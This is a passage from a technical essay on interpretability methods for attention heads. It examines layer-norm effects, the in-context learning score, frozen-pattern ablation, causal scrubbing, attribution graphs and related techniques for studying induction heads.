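The left-hand part is the head's own contribution. The rest is the change in the other components' combined contribution, which is usually far larger than one head's, so even a tiny change of scale can have a noticeable effect. For example, suppose a head contributes 0.1 to a logit of 10.0, and deleting it lowers *σ* by 1%. The other components' contribution then grows from 9.9 to 10.0, so the head appears to have no effect.

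*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimates of each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The first estimate keeps the LayerNorm scale from the intact run. The second subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the scale. The estimates differ on average by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

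Baroni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalization, and the gap between the two estimates was zero. Heimersheim (2024) had already produced such a version with 500 million tokens of extra training, in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the varying *σ* with a fixed average in one normalization at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement to let it recover. On a filtered test set, the final models' losses were between 0.03 and 0.10 nats higher than those of the best comparison model with normalization.

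The zero was inevitable because the two estimates are the same formula once the scale is constant. The 49% is more informative, but it covers only the direct route from a head to the logits, in a model with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, a last-layer head has no other route, so the pattern-preserving effect of deleting it is exactly the quantity Baroni and colleagues compared. The induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models are last-layer heads. The GPT-2 figure can't be assumed to hold for them, but it is a good reason to expect that freezing or recomputing the final scale could change their measured effect considerably.

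Some of the 49% may also be harmless, because a comparison based on the correct token's logit alone can include a shift that all tokens share. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which is why Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean logit when they trace predictions back to particular tokens.

Researchers shouldn't always freeze the scale, because some components affect the prediction by changing it. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which affect all logits about equally and so barely alter which token is ahead. Baroni and colleagues replaced the output of each of the three strongest with its average. The loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the version without normalization. These neurons work by changing *σ*, which makes the whole prediction more or less confident. An attention head could in principle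 do the same, and an ablation with frozen scales would not measure that effect.

Removing normalization doesn't by itself make a transformer's effects add up. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. The gate argument implies that this estimate would be exact for a single head's effect on a logit in an attention-only model with frozen patterns and scales. In GPT-2 Small, on 480 prompts that require the model to pick the right name, removing normalization did not improve the estimates. However, Baroni and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at a position, not one head's output, and let attention change freely. They attributed the remaining error to other nonlinearities. The obvious candidates are the MLP layers and the softmax inside attention, and an attention-only model with frozen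 patterns has neither.

### From logits to loss

The last nonlinearity affects every model, including a one-layer model with frozen scales. If *z* is the correct token's logit, the loss is

loss = −*z* + ln Σ exp(logit)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. To see what this does to the invented example, suppose that only one other token is in the running and that its logit stays at 2.0 throughout.

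| Heads removed | Logit of correct token | Probability | Loss (nats) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 83% | 0.18 | – |
| *a* | 3.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| *b* | 1.5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Both | 1.0 | 27% | 1.31 | 1.13 |

The effects of deleting each head separately add up to 0.1 more than the effect of deleting both when measured in logits, but to less when measured in loss. Deleting one head raises the loss by 0.13 and deleting the other raises it by 0.79, for a total of 0.92, while deleting both raises it by 1.13.

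This happens because raising the correct token's logit lowers the loss more when the model is unsure. If the correct token has probability *p*, a small increase in its logit lowers the loss by 1 − *p* times that increase. The loss therefore falls by about 0.17 nats per unit of logit at 83%, and by 0.62 at 38%. With head *b* present, head *a* adds 0.6 to the logit, and removing *a* raises the loss by 0.13 nats. With *b* already removed, *a* adds only 0.5, yet removing it raises the loss by 0.34 nats. No other part of the model is compensating for a removed head. Head *a* looks unimportant in the intact model because *b* already makes the correct token fairly likely.

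The same thing complicates comparing the loss on early and late tokens, which is how Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit at both the 50th and 500th tokens, and the model is more confident at the 500th. Deleting the head raises the early loss more than the late loss. This widens the gap between them, so the model seems to learn more from its context without the head, even though the head contributed equally at both positions.

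When a deletion changes the logits only slightly, the loss is close to linear and separate effects still roughly add up. This approximation is less reliable for induction heads, because a head that strongly copies a repeated name can change a logit a lot. A researcher who wants each head's share to add up can instead report the change in the difference between the correct token's logit and a competing token's, which is additive wherever the logits are. But the researcher then has to choose the competing token, and the result no longer measures in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues define it.

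## The in-context learning score and what the small-model experiments found

Olsson and colleagues condensed the losses from each ablation into one number by averaging the loss at the 500th token over all 10,000 texts, doing the same for the 50th, and taking the difference:

in-context learning score = Loss(500) − Loss(50)

Later tokens are easier to predict, so the score is normally negative, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. The sign convention varies between papers. Olsson and colleagues themselves reverse the subtraction when they describe how in-context learning develops during training, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reverses it throughout, under the name "token-loss difference". All scores below use the original definition, late loss minus early loss.

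Most of the trained models scored about −0.4, which means they typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

### A head's effect on the score

A head's attribution is the change in the score when a researcher removes that head:

attribution = score without the head − score of the intact model

Suppose an intact model has an average loss of 3.60 nats at the 50th token and 3.20 at the 500th, which gives a score of −0.40. Removing an induction head changes the losses to 3.62 and 3.57, and the score to −0.05. The head's attribution is the difference between the scores, +0.35, which is about seven eighths of the measured in-context learning.

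Subtracting the rise in early loss (0.02) from the rise in late loss (0.37) gives the same number, 0.35. A positive attribution therefore means that the removal did more harm late in the text than early. It doesn't measure how much harm the removal did overall.

Average losses at a single position are noisy, even with 10,000 texts. If losses at one position vary between texts with a standard deviation of 3 nats (an assumed figure), the score has a standard error of about 0.04. Attributions should be much more precise because the intact and ablated runs use the same texts. If a text's 500th token is unusually hard to guess, it is hard in both runs, so most of its effect cancels. It doesn't cancel in comparisons between papers that use different texts. Some later researchers average over neighboring positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses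 positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510 to smooth out spikes at single positions, and Aoyama and Wilcox use 40 to 60 and 450 to 550.

### The models and the phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, each from a single training run. They focused on twelve small models with one to six layers, six attention-only and six with MLP layers. They also trained small models on a dataset containing only books and compared the architecture with blended keys to ordinary controls. Finally, they examined six full-scale models with up to 13 billion parameters, but did not run ablations on them.

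The six attention-only models have 12 heads per layer and 252 heads in total, so ablating every head at each model's 200 snapshots takes 50,400 ablations. The six models with MLP layers would need another 50,400. The published total of "more than 50,000" is therefore either a loose lower bound or a count for only one series.

The team repeated the ablations throughout training to study an event they call the phase change. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the score of every model with more than one layer moved abruptly from weaker than −0.15 to about −0.4, and stayed there for the rest of training. They estimate that over 75% of the final in-context learning formed in this window, as did induction heads. The overall loss also temporarily fell faster, leaving a visible bump in an otherwise smooth curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

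The timing of the phase change is less precise than it looks, because the paper's details on the small models put it at 1 to 3 billion tokens instead. The difference matters because the team changed two training settings on a schedule. The learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier window, and the weight decay dropped at about 5 billion, at the edge of the later one. Olsson and colleagues don't think either change caused the phase change, and they are probably right. One-layer models trained on the same schedule had no phase change, and blending the keys made it come earlier in two-layer models. The timing also differs between model families. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the score of the Pythia models improved most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, as induction heads emerged. In their own small GPT-2 models, the two-layer version diverged from the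 one-layer version between 32 and 64 million tokens.

The coincidence in time is weaker evidence in the full-scale models because they have fewer snapshots. The small models have one every 50 million tokens, so dozens fall within the phase change. The team saved the full-scale models only each time the number of training steps doubled. Those with up to 16 layers have just one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion.

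Even if induction heads formed exactly when the score improved, the two changes could have a common cause. The phase change might be when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form. Transformers are also not the only models whose scores improve suddenly. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) reports a sudden improvement in most of the architectures it compares, which include recurrent and convolutional networks.

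The other possibility is that the mechanism changes later while the score stays the same. A model's loss at the 50th token keeps falling after the phase change, and Olsson and colleagues think that reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats is harder when it is already lower. Induction heads could produce the whole gap at 5 billion tokens but only part of it at 10 billion, while some newer mechanism produces the rest. Removing heads at every snapshot is a way to test this.

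### The before-and-after vector

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether removing each head undoes what the model learned during the phase change. This measure doesn't involve the 50th or 500th token.

Each snapshot has a list of 10,000 losses, one from each text and always at the same token. Subtracting the list for the start of the phase change from the list for the end shows which predictions got better and which got worse. Dividing this difference by its length gives a vector of length one, called the before-and-after vector. Removing a head from a snapshot also changes the 10,000 losses. The dot product of this change with the before-and-after vector measures how far the removal moves the model in the vector's direction. A negative result means that the removal moves the model back.

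An invented example with three tokens instead of 10,000 shows the calculation. The first two are the cases from the Harry Potter paragraph.

| Change in loss (nats) | Phase change | Induction head removed | Some other head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys" | −3.0 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| "Potter" after the first "Mrs Potter" cue | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| An unrelated word | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
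| Dot product with the before-and-after vector | | −2.06 | −0.19 |

The phase-change column has a length of √10, or 3.16, so a removal that exactly reversed the phase change would score −3.16. Removing the induction head undoes about 65% of the phase change. Removing the other head raises the loss on every prediction by the same amount, but its dot product is also slightly negative because losses mostly fall during the phase change, and any uniform increase in loss partly reverses that fall. A small negative value is therefore weak evidence about a head, and comparing it with the values for other heads in the same model is more informative than looking at its sign.

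Olsson and colleagues found that the dot product was negative for induction heads, as expected if these heads produce the new behavior. An advantage of this measure is that it uses tokens from throughout the text and does not subtract early losses from late ones. But it is not specific to in-context learning, because the vector also includes improvements from the vocabulary and facts that a model learns over billions of training tokens.

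One head in the six-layer attention-only model shows why it is useful to compare the two measures. It developed in the second half of training and was not an induction head, but removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. Olsson and colleagues list this among their unexplained findings.

### What removing the heads showed

In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This is good evidence against a later change of mechanism in these models. It also counts against the hypothesis that a common cause produced both induction heads and a separate mechanism for in-context learning, since removing the heads should then have left most of the gap in loss between early and late tokens intact.

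The results for the small models with MLP layers were broadly the same, with a few exceptions that Olsson and colleagues do not explain. In the six-layer model, removing one particular induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. In the four-layer model, the effects of removing heads had much less pronounced peaks than in any other model.

They graded their evidence separately for two claims, that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning and that they contribute most of it:

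| Claim | Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Ablations | Strong | Strong | None |
| Some | All arguments | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| Most | Ablations | Strong | Medium | None |
| Most | All arguments | Strong | Medium | Medium |

Of the paper's six arguments, its authors grade only the ablations as strong evidence for the claim about most in-context learning. Without them, the evidence for small attention-only models would be medium at best. The two medium grades in the bottom row are based on different kinds of evidence, which is causal for small models with MLP layers and correlational for full-scale models.

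Olsson and colleagues are more cautious in their text than in their table. They are comfortable concluding that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but they call the evidence for models with MLP layers "only suggestive". This is because MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads, and similar heads can mask each other's importance.

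The grades seem fair, as long as "contribute" means what a head adds to the prediction with all attention patterns frozen. The main weakness is the narrow range of models. All the small models have the same width and the same number of heads per layer, and those trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order. The models trained on books went through the phase change in the same way, so the choice of dataset probably doesn't explain it. But one training run per model makes it hard to tell how much a head's attribution would vary between runs.

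### Why damaging a model can improve its score

Removing most of the other heads *increased* in-context learning as the score measures it. Olsson and colleagues admit that this seems "kind of crazy" at first, since a damaged model should not be better at anything. The invented model from before shows how it can happen:

| Head removed | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Score | Attribution |
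|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 3.20 | −0.40 | – |
| Induction head | 3.62 | 3.57 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| Head that matters more early | 3.90 | 3.35 | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Head that matters equally everywhere | 3.80 | 3.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

In the third case, the model became worse at both positions. The early loss rose by 0.30 and the late loss by only 0.15, so the gap widened and the score went from −0.40 to −0.55.

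Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can predict some tokens in two ways. It may expect "Potter" after "Harry" because the name was common in its training data, or because the name has already occurred in the text. If a researcher removes a head that supplies knowledge from training, nothing can replace that knowledge near the start of a text. By the 500th token, though, the name has probably appeared, and an induction head can copy it. The model then uses in-context learning to make predictions that it would otherwise have made without it.

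This explanation is plausible and fits how the loss depends on confidence, since lowering the correct token's logit by a given amount raises the loss less when the model is already fairly sure of that token. Olsson and colleagues don't report a test of the explanation, but the losses they saved would allow one. If it is right, the late tokens whose loss barely rises should mostly be tokens that have already occurred in the same text.

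The anomaly also affects how to read the main result. If attributions added up exactly, those of all the heads in the invented model would total about 0.40, because a model without heads can't use earlier tokens and would score about zero. But if most heads have negative attributions, the induction heads' attributions have to total more than 0.40. For example, if the other heads totaled −0.20, the induction heads would total 0.60, or 150% of the model's in-context learning. "Almost all" is therefore not a percentage in the usual sense, but the ablations do support the claim that the heads with large positive attributions are induction heads.

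The induction heads' own attributions seem unlikely to be an artifact of the same kind. A positive attribution can come from a fall in the early loss as well as a rise in the late one, and induction heads do make some predictions worse, as with "Mrs Potter", so removing one could lower the early loss. But to erase a gap of 0.4 nats that way, removing a head would have to make the model much better at the 50th token, which is hard to believe. The before-and-after vector gives some further evidence for the induction heads' role, and it doesn't depend on subtracting one position from another.

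The fourth case in the table is in some ways more troubling than the third, because a head that lowers the loss by 0.20 nats at every position gets an attribution of zero even if the whole reduction comes from using context. A head that reads the last ten tokens would get zero for this reason, since there are ten tokens to read at the 50th position as well as at the 500th.

A similar pattern appears in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. The experiment replaced the outputs of 9% of the heads with average values and recorded the rise in loss at every position. For induction heads, the rise kept growing with position. For function-vector heads, it was larger at early positions, apart from the first few tokens,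 and then stayed roughly level, so much of it cancels when one position's loss is subtracted from another's to get the score. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads still mattered more for predicting late tokens, but removing induction heads changed the score more.

The same problem arises when researchers compare intact models. The paper also tests a looped model, which runs some of its layers twice in each pass. This model had a higher loss than the ordinary one throughout the text, but it scored better because it was especially poor at early tokens, which widened the gap between its early and late losses. The scores of all the models in the paper weakened during training because the models improved more on early tokens than on late ones. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the models were getting worse at using context.

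The score is still useful because it can distinguish models with similar average losses, such as the LSTM and convolutional network in *Is attention required for ICL?*, whose scores clearly differed. But an attribution is much easier to interpret when a paper also gives the two changes in loss behind it, because readers can then tell a head that helps late predictions from one whose removal worsens early ones.

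### Why the 50th and 500th tokens

Olsson and colleagues describe their choice of positions as somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token is near the end of a 512-token text. By the 50th, a model has enough context to identify basic facts such as the language and the type of document, but most of the text is still to come. They checked in two ways whether other positions would have led to different conclusions.

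The first check on the phase change was a plot of how fast the loss falls as the position increases. It used the logarithm of the position because each further token adds less than the one before. The position doubles about 3.3 times between the 50th and 500th tokens, so a score of −0.4 corresponds to an average fall of about 0.12 nats per doubling. After the phase change, the loss kept improving past around the 50th token, where it had largely stopped improving before the change.

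This shows that the sudden change doesn't depend on choosing the 500th token, since other positions well beyond the 50th should show it too. It gives less reason to think that the choice of the 50th token doesn't matter. If, before the phase change, the loss already fell over the first 50 tokens, the models were already using context, and a score that starts at the 50th token leaves this out. Starting at the 5th token would have given a stronger score before the phase change and made the jump proportionally smaller. The claims that most in-context learning forms in the phase change and that induction heads provide almost all of it are therefore about what a model gains after the first 50 tokens.

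The second check tested whether a puzzling result depended on how the score was defined. After the phase change, the score was about −0.4 for all the models, from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. For the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the last token of a much longer text, the 8,192nd, with the loss at various earlier positions. The differences between models remained small for every position they tried, and for some positions small models did slightly better.

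Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, their loss falls by about as much as a small model's. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models get more information from the first few tokens, perhaps because they know more about the world. If so, the score leaves out much of large models' advantage in using context, because it only measures the drop in loss over later tokens.

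In other settings, the choice of positions can change the conclusion. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) studies models that infer a numerical rule from example pairs. It scores the early examples, which a model needs to find the rule at all, separately from the later ones, which only help it refine its estimate. Early in one stage of training, the models got better at learning from early examples and worse at learning from late ones. Later, the score for late examples leveled off while the score for early ones kept improving. Ordinary text has no clear point at which a model has seen enough, so the effect may be weaker there.

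Olsson and colleagues ran both checks on intact models, so the checks don't show whether a head's attribution would stay the same if the score used other positions. Attributions for induction heads probably would change. In the larger models, removing these heads did more harm at later positions, so a later endpoint should give them larger attributions. Since the team saved the loss at every token in every ablation run, they could recalculate the attributions for any pair of positions up to the 512th token without rerunning a model.

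## What frozen patterns hide

A head can influence a prediction by changing where later heads attend, and an ablation with frozen patterns leaves this influence out. It is nearly all that some heads contribute, most clearly the previous-token head. The induction head relies on the previous-token head to find the right token to copy, but when patterns are frozen, the induction head still attends to that token after the previous-token head is removed.

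### A necessary head with a small effect

Invented numbers for the text "a b c a b" show how much the method can miss. Suppose that at the final "b" the induction head gives 0.8 of its attention to "c" and 0.2 to the special token at the start of the text, from which it copies nothing. The logit of the right continuation, "c", then has four parts:

- 1.0 from everything other than these two heads
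- 0.2 straight from the previous-token head, whose output at the final "b" encodes the "a" before it
- 3.2 from the identity of "c", which the induction head copies (0.8 × 4.0)
- 0.2 from the "preceded by b" information that the previous-token head wrote at "c" and the induction head carries along (0.8 × 0.25)

The total is 4.6. If a researcher deletes the previous-token head and lets the model recompute its attention, the induction head finds no match and attends only to the start token. The last column of the table assumes one other candidate token, with a logit of 2.0.

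| Previous-token head | Induction head's attention | Logit of "c" | Drop in logit | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | As in the intact run | 4.6 | – | – |
| Deleted | As in the intact run | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Deleted | Recomputed | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.24 |
| Present | As in the run without the head | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.10 |

The full effect of deleting the head is a drop of 3.6 in the logit. Of this, 0.4 comes from information that travels through the induction head's values or straight to the logits, and 3.2 comes from the change in the induction head's attention. Pattern-preserving ablation measures only the 0.4, a ninth of the full effect on the logit. It captures less than 3% of the full effect on the loss, because the model is still confident after such a small drop in the logit.

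Deleting the induction head lowers the logit by 3.4 under either method. Under full ablation, the two heads have similar effects, 3.6 and 3.4, because the prediction fails if either is removed. These effects sum to 7.0, but deleting both heads lowers the logit by only 3.6. With frozen patterns, the effects are 0.4 and 3.4, and their sum of 3.8 is close to the true total. However, this method attributes the match entirely to the induction head, although both heads are needed to make it.

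The last row of the table shows that the split is not quite unique. The previous-token head stays in place, but the induction head uses the attention pattern from the run in which the previous-token head was removed. The logit drops by 3.4 instead of 3.2. The extra 0.2 comes from losing the "preceded by b" information, which reaches the prediction only if the previous-token head writes it and the induction head attends to "c", so removing the first head's output or changing the second head's pattern is enough to lose it.

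A researcher can measure the hidden part in a real model by running both kinds of ablation on the same texts and subtracting one effect from the other, which takes only one extra pass per head. Olsson and colleagues write that their full-ablation results are in the appendix, but the appendix only describes the procedure. In their attention-only models, the missing results matter little for the induction heads, because those are in the last layer, but the full effect of every earlier head remains unknown.

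### A direct effect, in causal terms

The method measures what statisticians call a natural direct effect. In causal mediation analysis, a treatment affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain this with an example from Judea Pearl (2001). A drug gives some patients headaches, which lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the effect it would have if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its natural indirect effect is what would happen if patients didn't take the drug but took the aspirin it would have led them to take.

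In pattern-preserving ablation, the treatment is the deletion of a head, the mediator is the set of later attention patterns, and the outcome is the loss:

direct effect = Loss(head deleted, intact patterns) − Loss(head present, intact patterns)

The 0.4 in the example is a direct effect of this kind, measured on the logit, and the 3.4 in the last row is the indirect effect. Doctors can't observe either effect in a single patient, who can't both take the drug and go without it. Vig and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise with neural networks, because researchers can run the same text through a model under any intervention.

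Vig and colleagues were among the first to apply these definitions to language models, and attention was one of the mediators they studied. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of two continuations, "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming", which suggests the farmer. To measure the direct effect of changing "she" to "he", they made the change but held a head's attention weights at their original values. To measure the indirect effect through that head, they kept "she" but gave the head the weights it would have had with "he".

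In GPT-2 Small, setting the attention of only 10 heads this way had as large an effect as setting the attention of all 144. Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. This is encouraging for splitting a head's effect into a direct part and a part that goes through attention, but their experiments covered only one kind of behavior and changed the input text instead of deleting a head.

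The second run of a pattern-preserving ablation also puts the model into a hybrid state that might not arise from any input. The induction head attends to "c" as if "c" carried the label "preceded by b", but the ablation has removed that label. This can't happen in an ordinary run, because the model computes every attention pattern from its actual residual stream. Full ablation also puts the model into an unusual state, since few texts would make a head output exactly zero, but the model still computes the later patterns from that state. In an attention-only model the mismatch does limited harm, because everything after the frozen patterns is linear apart from layer normalization.

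### When the direct effect answers the question

Researchers need the direct effect to identify which heads supply the information that ends up in the prediction. Full ablation measures this poorly because deleting one early head can disturb the attention of dozens of later ones, and everything they would have contributed is then attributed to the early head. Freezing the patterns lets researchers distinguish, for example, whether a model predicts a repeated surname by copying it from the text or by recalling it from training.

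The direct effect is a misleading guide to which heads a model needs. Pruning every head with a small frozen-pattern effect might remove the previous-token heads and eliminate induction altogether. Using these effects to search for the parts of a circuit would identify the head that copies but miss the head that lets it find what to copy.

Freezing the patterns can even give a head's measured contribution the wrong sign. Suppose that the previous-token head's direct contribution to the logit of "c" is −0.5 instead of 0.2, because "a b" usually precedes some other token. The intact logit is then 3.9. Deleting the head with frozen patterns raises it to 4.2, so the head looks harmful, but full ablation lowers it to 1.0. Something similar may have happened in Olsson and colleagues' experiments, where removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. The published results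 can't rule out that some of those heads are essential to the induction heads.

### Replacing a pattern by hand

Another way to study attention is to overwrite a head's pattern with one that a researcher has designed, as Adam Scherlis did with two-layer attention-only models in the replication printed with the 2022 paper. He expressed the results as the share of the damage from deleting a head that the designed pattern avoids:

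share recovered = (loss with head deleted − loss with designed pattern) / (loss with head deleted − intact loss)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.20 and deleting the head raises it to 3.60. A designed pattern that gives a loss of 3.204 would recover 99% of the increase. Scherlis reports 99% for the previous-token head and about 75% for his best pattern for the induction head.

The 99% is good evidence about what the previous-token head does, because it means almost nothing is lost if the head ignores the content of the text when choosing where to attend. But Scherlis doesn't say in his short comment whether later heads could change their attention when he deleted the head. If their patterns were frozen, the deletion did little damage to begin with, and recovering 99% of it is less impressive.

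A designed pattern tests only where a head needs to attend, not which earlier heads the model uses to determine that. Scherlis used the weights to investigate this, and found that the previous-token head copies token identities into a separate part of the residual stream and that the induction head's QK circuit translates them back to compare them with the current token.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood later tested the textbook account more strictly with a method called causal scrubbing. They replaced every input that the account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from a different text. If the account is right, the replacements should not make the model's predictions worse.

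The experiment used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be helpful. Running the model's two induction heads on the wrong text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table below shows the percentage of this gap that each version of the account recovered. The first three columns of figures give the results of testing one kind of input at a time, and the last gives the results of testing all three together.

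| What the induction heads' inputs depend on | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also the real patterns of the previous-token head and three others, for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |

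In the textbook circuit, the queries come only from the current token, the keys only from the previous-token head, and the values only from the token that the induction head attends to. Together these claims recovered just 35% of the gap. The circuit is partly right, since the later versions all build on it, but the heads draw on much more than it includes.

The textbook version leaves out first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. It also leaves out the previous-token head's exceptions. At "ve" in "I've", for example, that head partly skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers then replaced the real patterns with simple rules that covered some of these cases, and recovered 89%.

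The first row of the table also gives a rough idea of how much frozen patterns can hide. Computing the induction heads' values from another text's first-layer output reduced the gap by 10%, while doing the same for their queries reduced it by 49%. Pattern-preserving ablation measures influence through values but not through queries. In this model, it would therefore miss most of the first-layer heads' influence on the induction heads, even before counting influence through keys, which are the previous-token head's main route.

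The 35% is not directly comparable with Scherlis's figures. Scherlis deleted heads and supplied the induction head's attention pattern directly. In causal scrubbing, the researchers instead ran heads on the wrong text, and the model had to compute the pattern from the inputs they left intact.

### The same problem in attribution graphs

The same blind spot appears in work on much larger models. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at an answer. These graphs show how strongly each part of a computation influences the next. The parts are features, units that tend to stand for something recognizable, such as the name "Sally". The researchers froze the attention patterns so that direct influences between features would be linear and add up.

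For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph shows a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt" earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers could already explain this in a two-layer model, so in this respect the newer method may even be a step back.

The problem is more obvious with a multiple-choice question. When asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the tokens of option B. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step affects the output by directing attention to option B. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where frozen patterns made their graphs "essentially useless".

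A few months later, Kamath and colleagues added the missing explanation of attention. A head's score for a pair of positions, before softmax, is a product of the two residual streams with W_QK between them. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score(*i*, *j*) = Σ_f Σ_g  *f*ᵀ W_QK *g*

Here *f* runs over the features at the attending position *i*, and *g* over those at position *j*. Bias and error terms add to the sum in the same way. Listing the largest terms shows what made a head attend where it did. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so they knew which heads to examine.

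Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the induction circuit for "Aunt Sally", in a less literal form than in small models. Some heads move information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" becomes active. The heads that later copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers tested this by suppressing that feature on "Sally" only where the heads compute their attention scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This test is nearly the opposite of a pattern-preserving ablation, because it changes what a head matches on but not the information it copies.

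In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, Haiku's answer changed accordingly.

They also found a case in which the answer depends mostly on which heads attend. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers draw on similar information from the word "banana", but one set of heads carries it when the color fits and another set when it doesn't. An ablation with frozen patterns would correctly show that these heads matter. It would show little or no effect from the earlier components that supply the color if they only determine which set attends.

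The main limitation of this method is that it explains a position's score, but the attention a position gets also depends on the other positions' scores. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 3 and 1, so that the first gets 88% of its attention. If a pair of features adds 2 to the first score alone, that share rises to 98%, but if the second score also rises by 2, the share stays at 88%. The attribution at the first position is 2 in both cases. Kamath and colleagues calculate attributions for every position, but they have to look for competition between positions by hand.

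### What makes a head attend

Another recent method deals with this competition directly. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from one head attending from one token to another, and look for the earlier outputs that cause it to do so. Their method, ACC++, works as follows:

1. It splits the head's W_QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys.
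2. It treats each earlier component's output along each direction as a separate candidate signal.
3. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after softmax, which takes the scores of all other positions into account.
4. It removes the candidates one by one, starting with the highest-ranked and recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

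The procedure treats the signals removed by then as causes. Repeating it for the heads that sent them traces a circuit back through the model.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on short texts that introduce two people, such as Alice and Bob, then repeat one name and break off where the other should follow, as in "Bob gave a drink to". The circuits it found had an average of 154 connections in GPT-2 Small, compared with 639 under the method's predecessor, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 7,086. Franco and colleagues then used a language model to describe the signals and check the descriptions against new examples. They judged 63% of the signals interpretable in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The criterion is fairly lenient, since a description only has to do better than chance.

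ACC++ covers what pattern-preserving ablation leaves out. It calculates whether a head would still attend to a token, but doesn't rerun the model to see how the prediction changes. Franco and colleagues did remove some of the signals from the running model, which often affected its ability to choose the right name. However, each ACC++ circuit describes a single prompt, so it can't show a head's share of in-context learning.

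*Every Component Is a Lookup* uses a method called UNPACK, which keeps all attention weights at their values from an ordinary run, as a pattern-preserving ablation does, but also gives credit to the components that produced those weights. UNPACK starts from the predicted token and passes credit backward. At each head, it divides the credit into thirds, one each for the components that supplied the head's queries, keys and values.

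This recovers the previous-token head's role. On 100 Alice-and-Bob prompts, UNPACK traced credit back from four induction heads in GPT-2 Small. Previous-token heads were among the sources of the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3 among the earlier heads (not counting the first layer). Earlier researchers established this connection by intervening on the model, whereas UNPACK found it from ordinary runs. The method can identify which components contribute to a head's attention, but it can't show how much of the head's effect goes through attention, because the equal split into thirds is an assumption.

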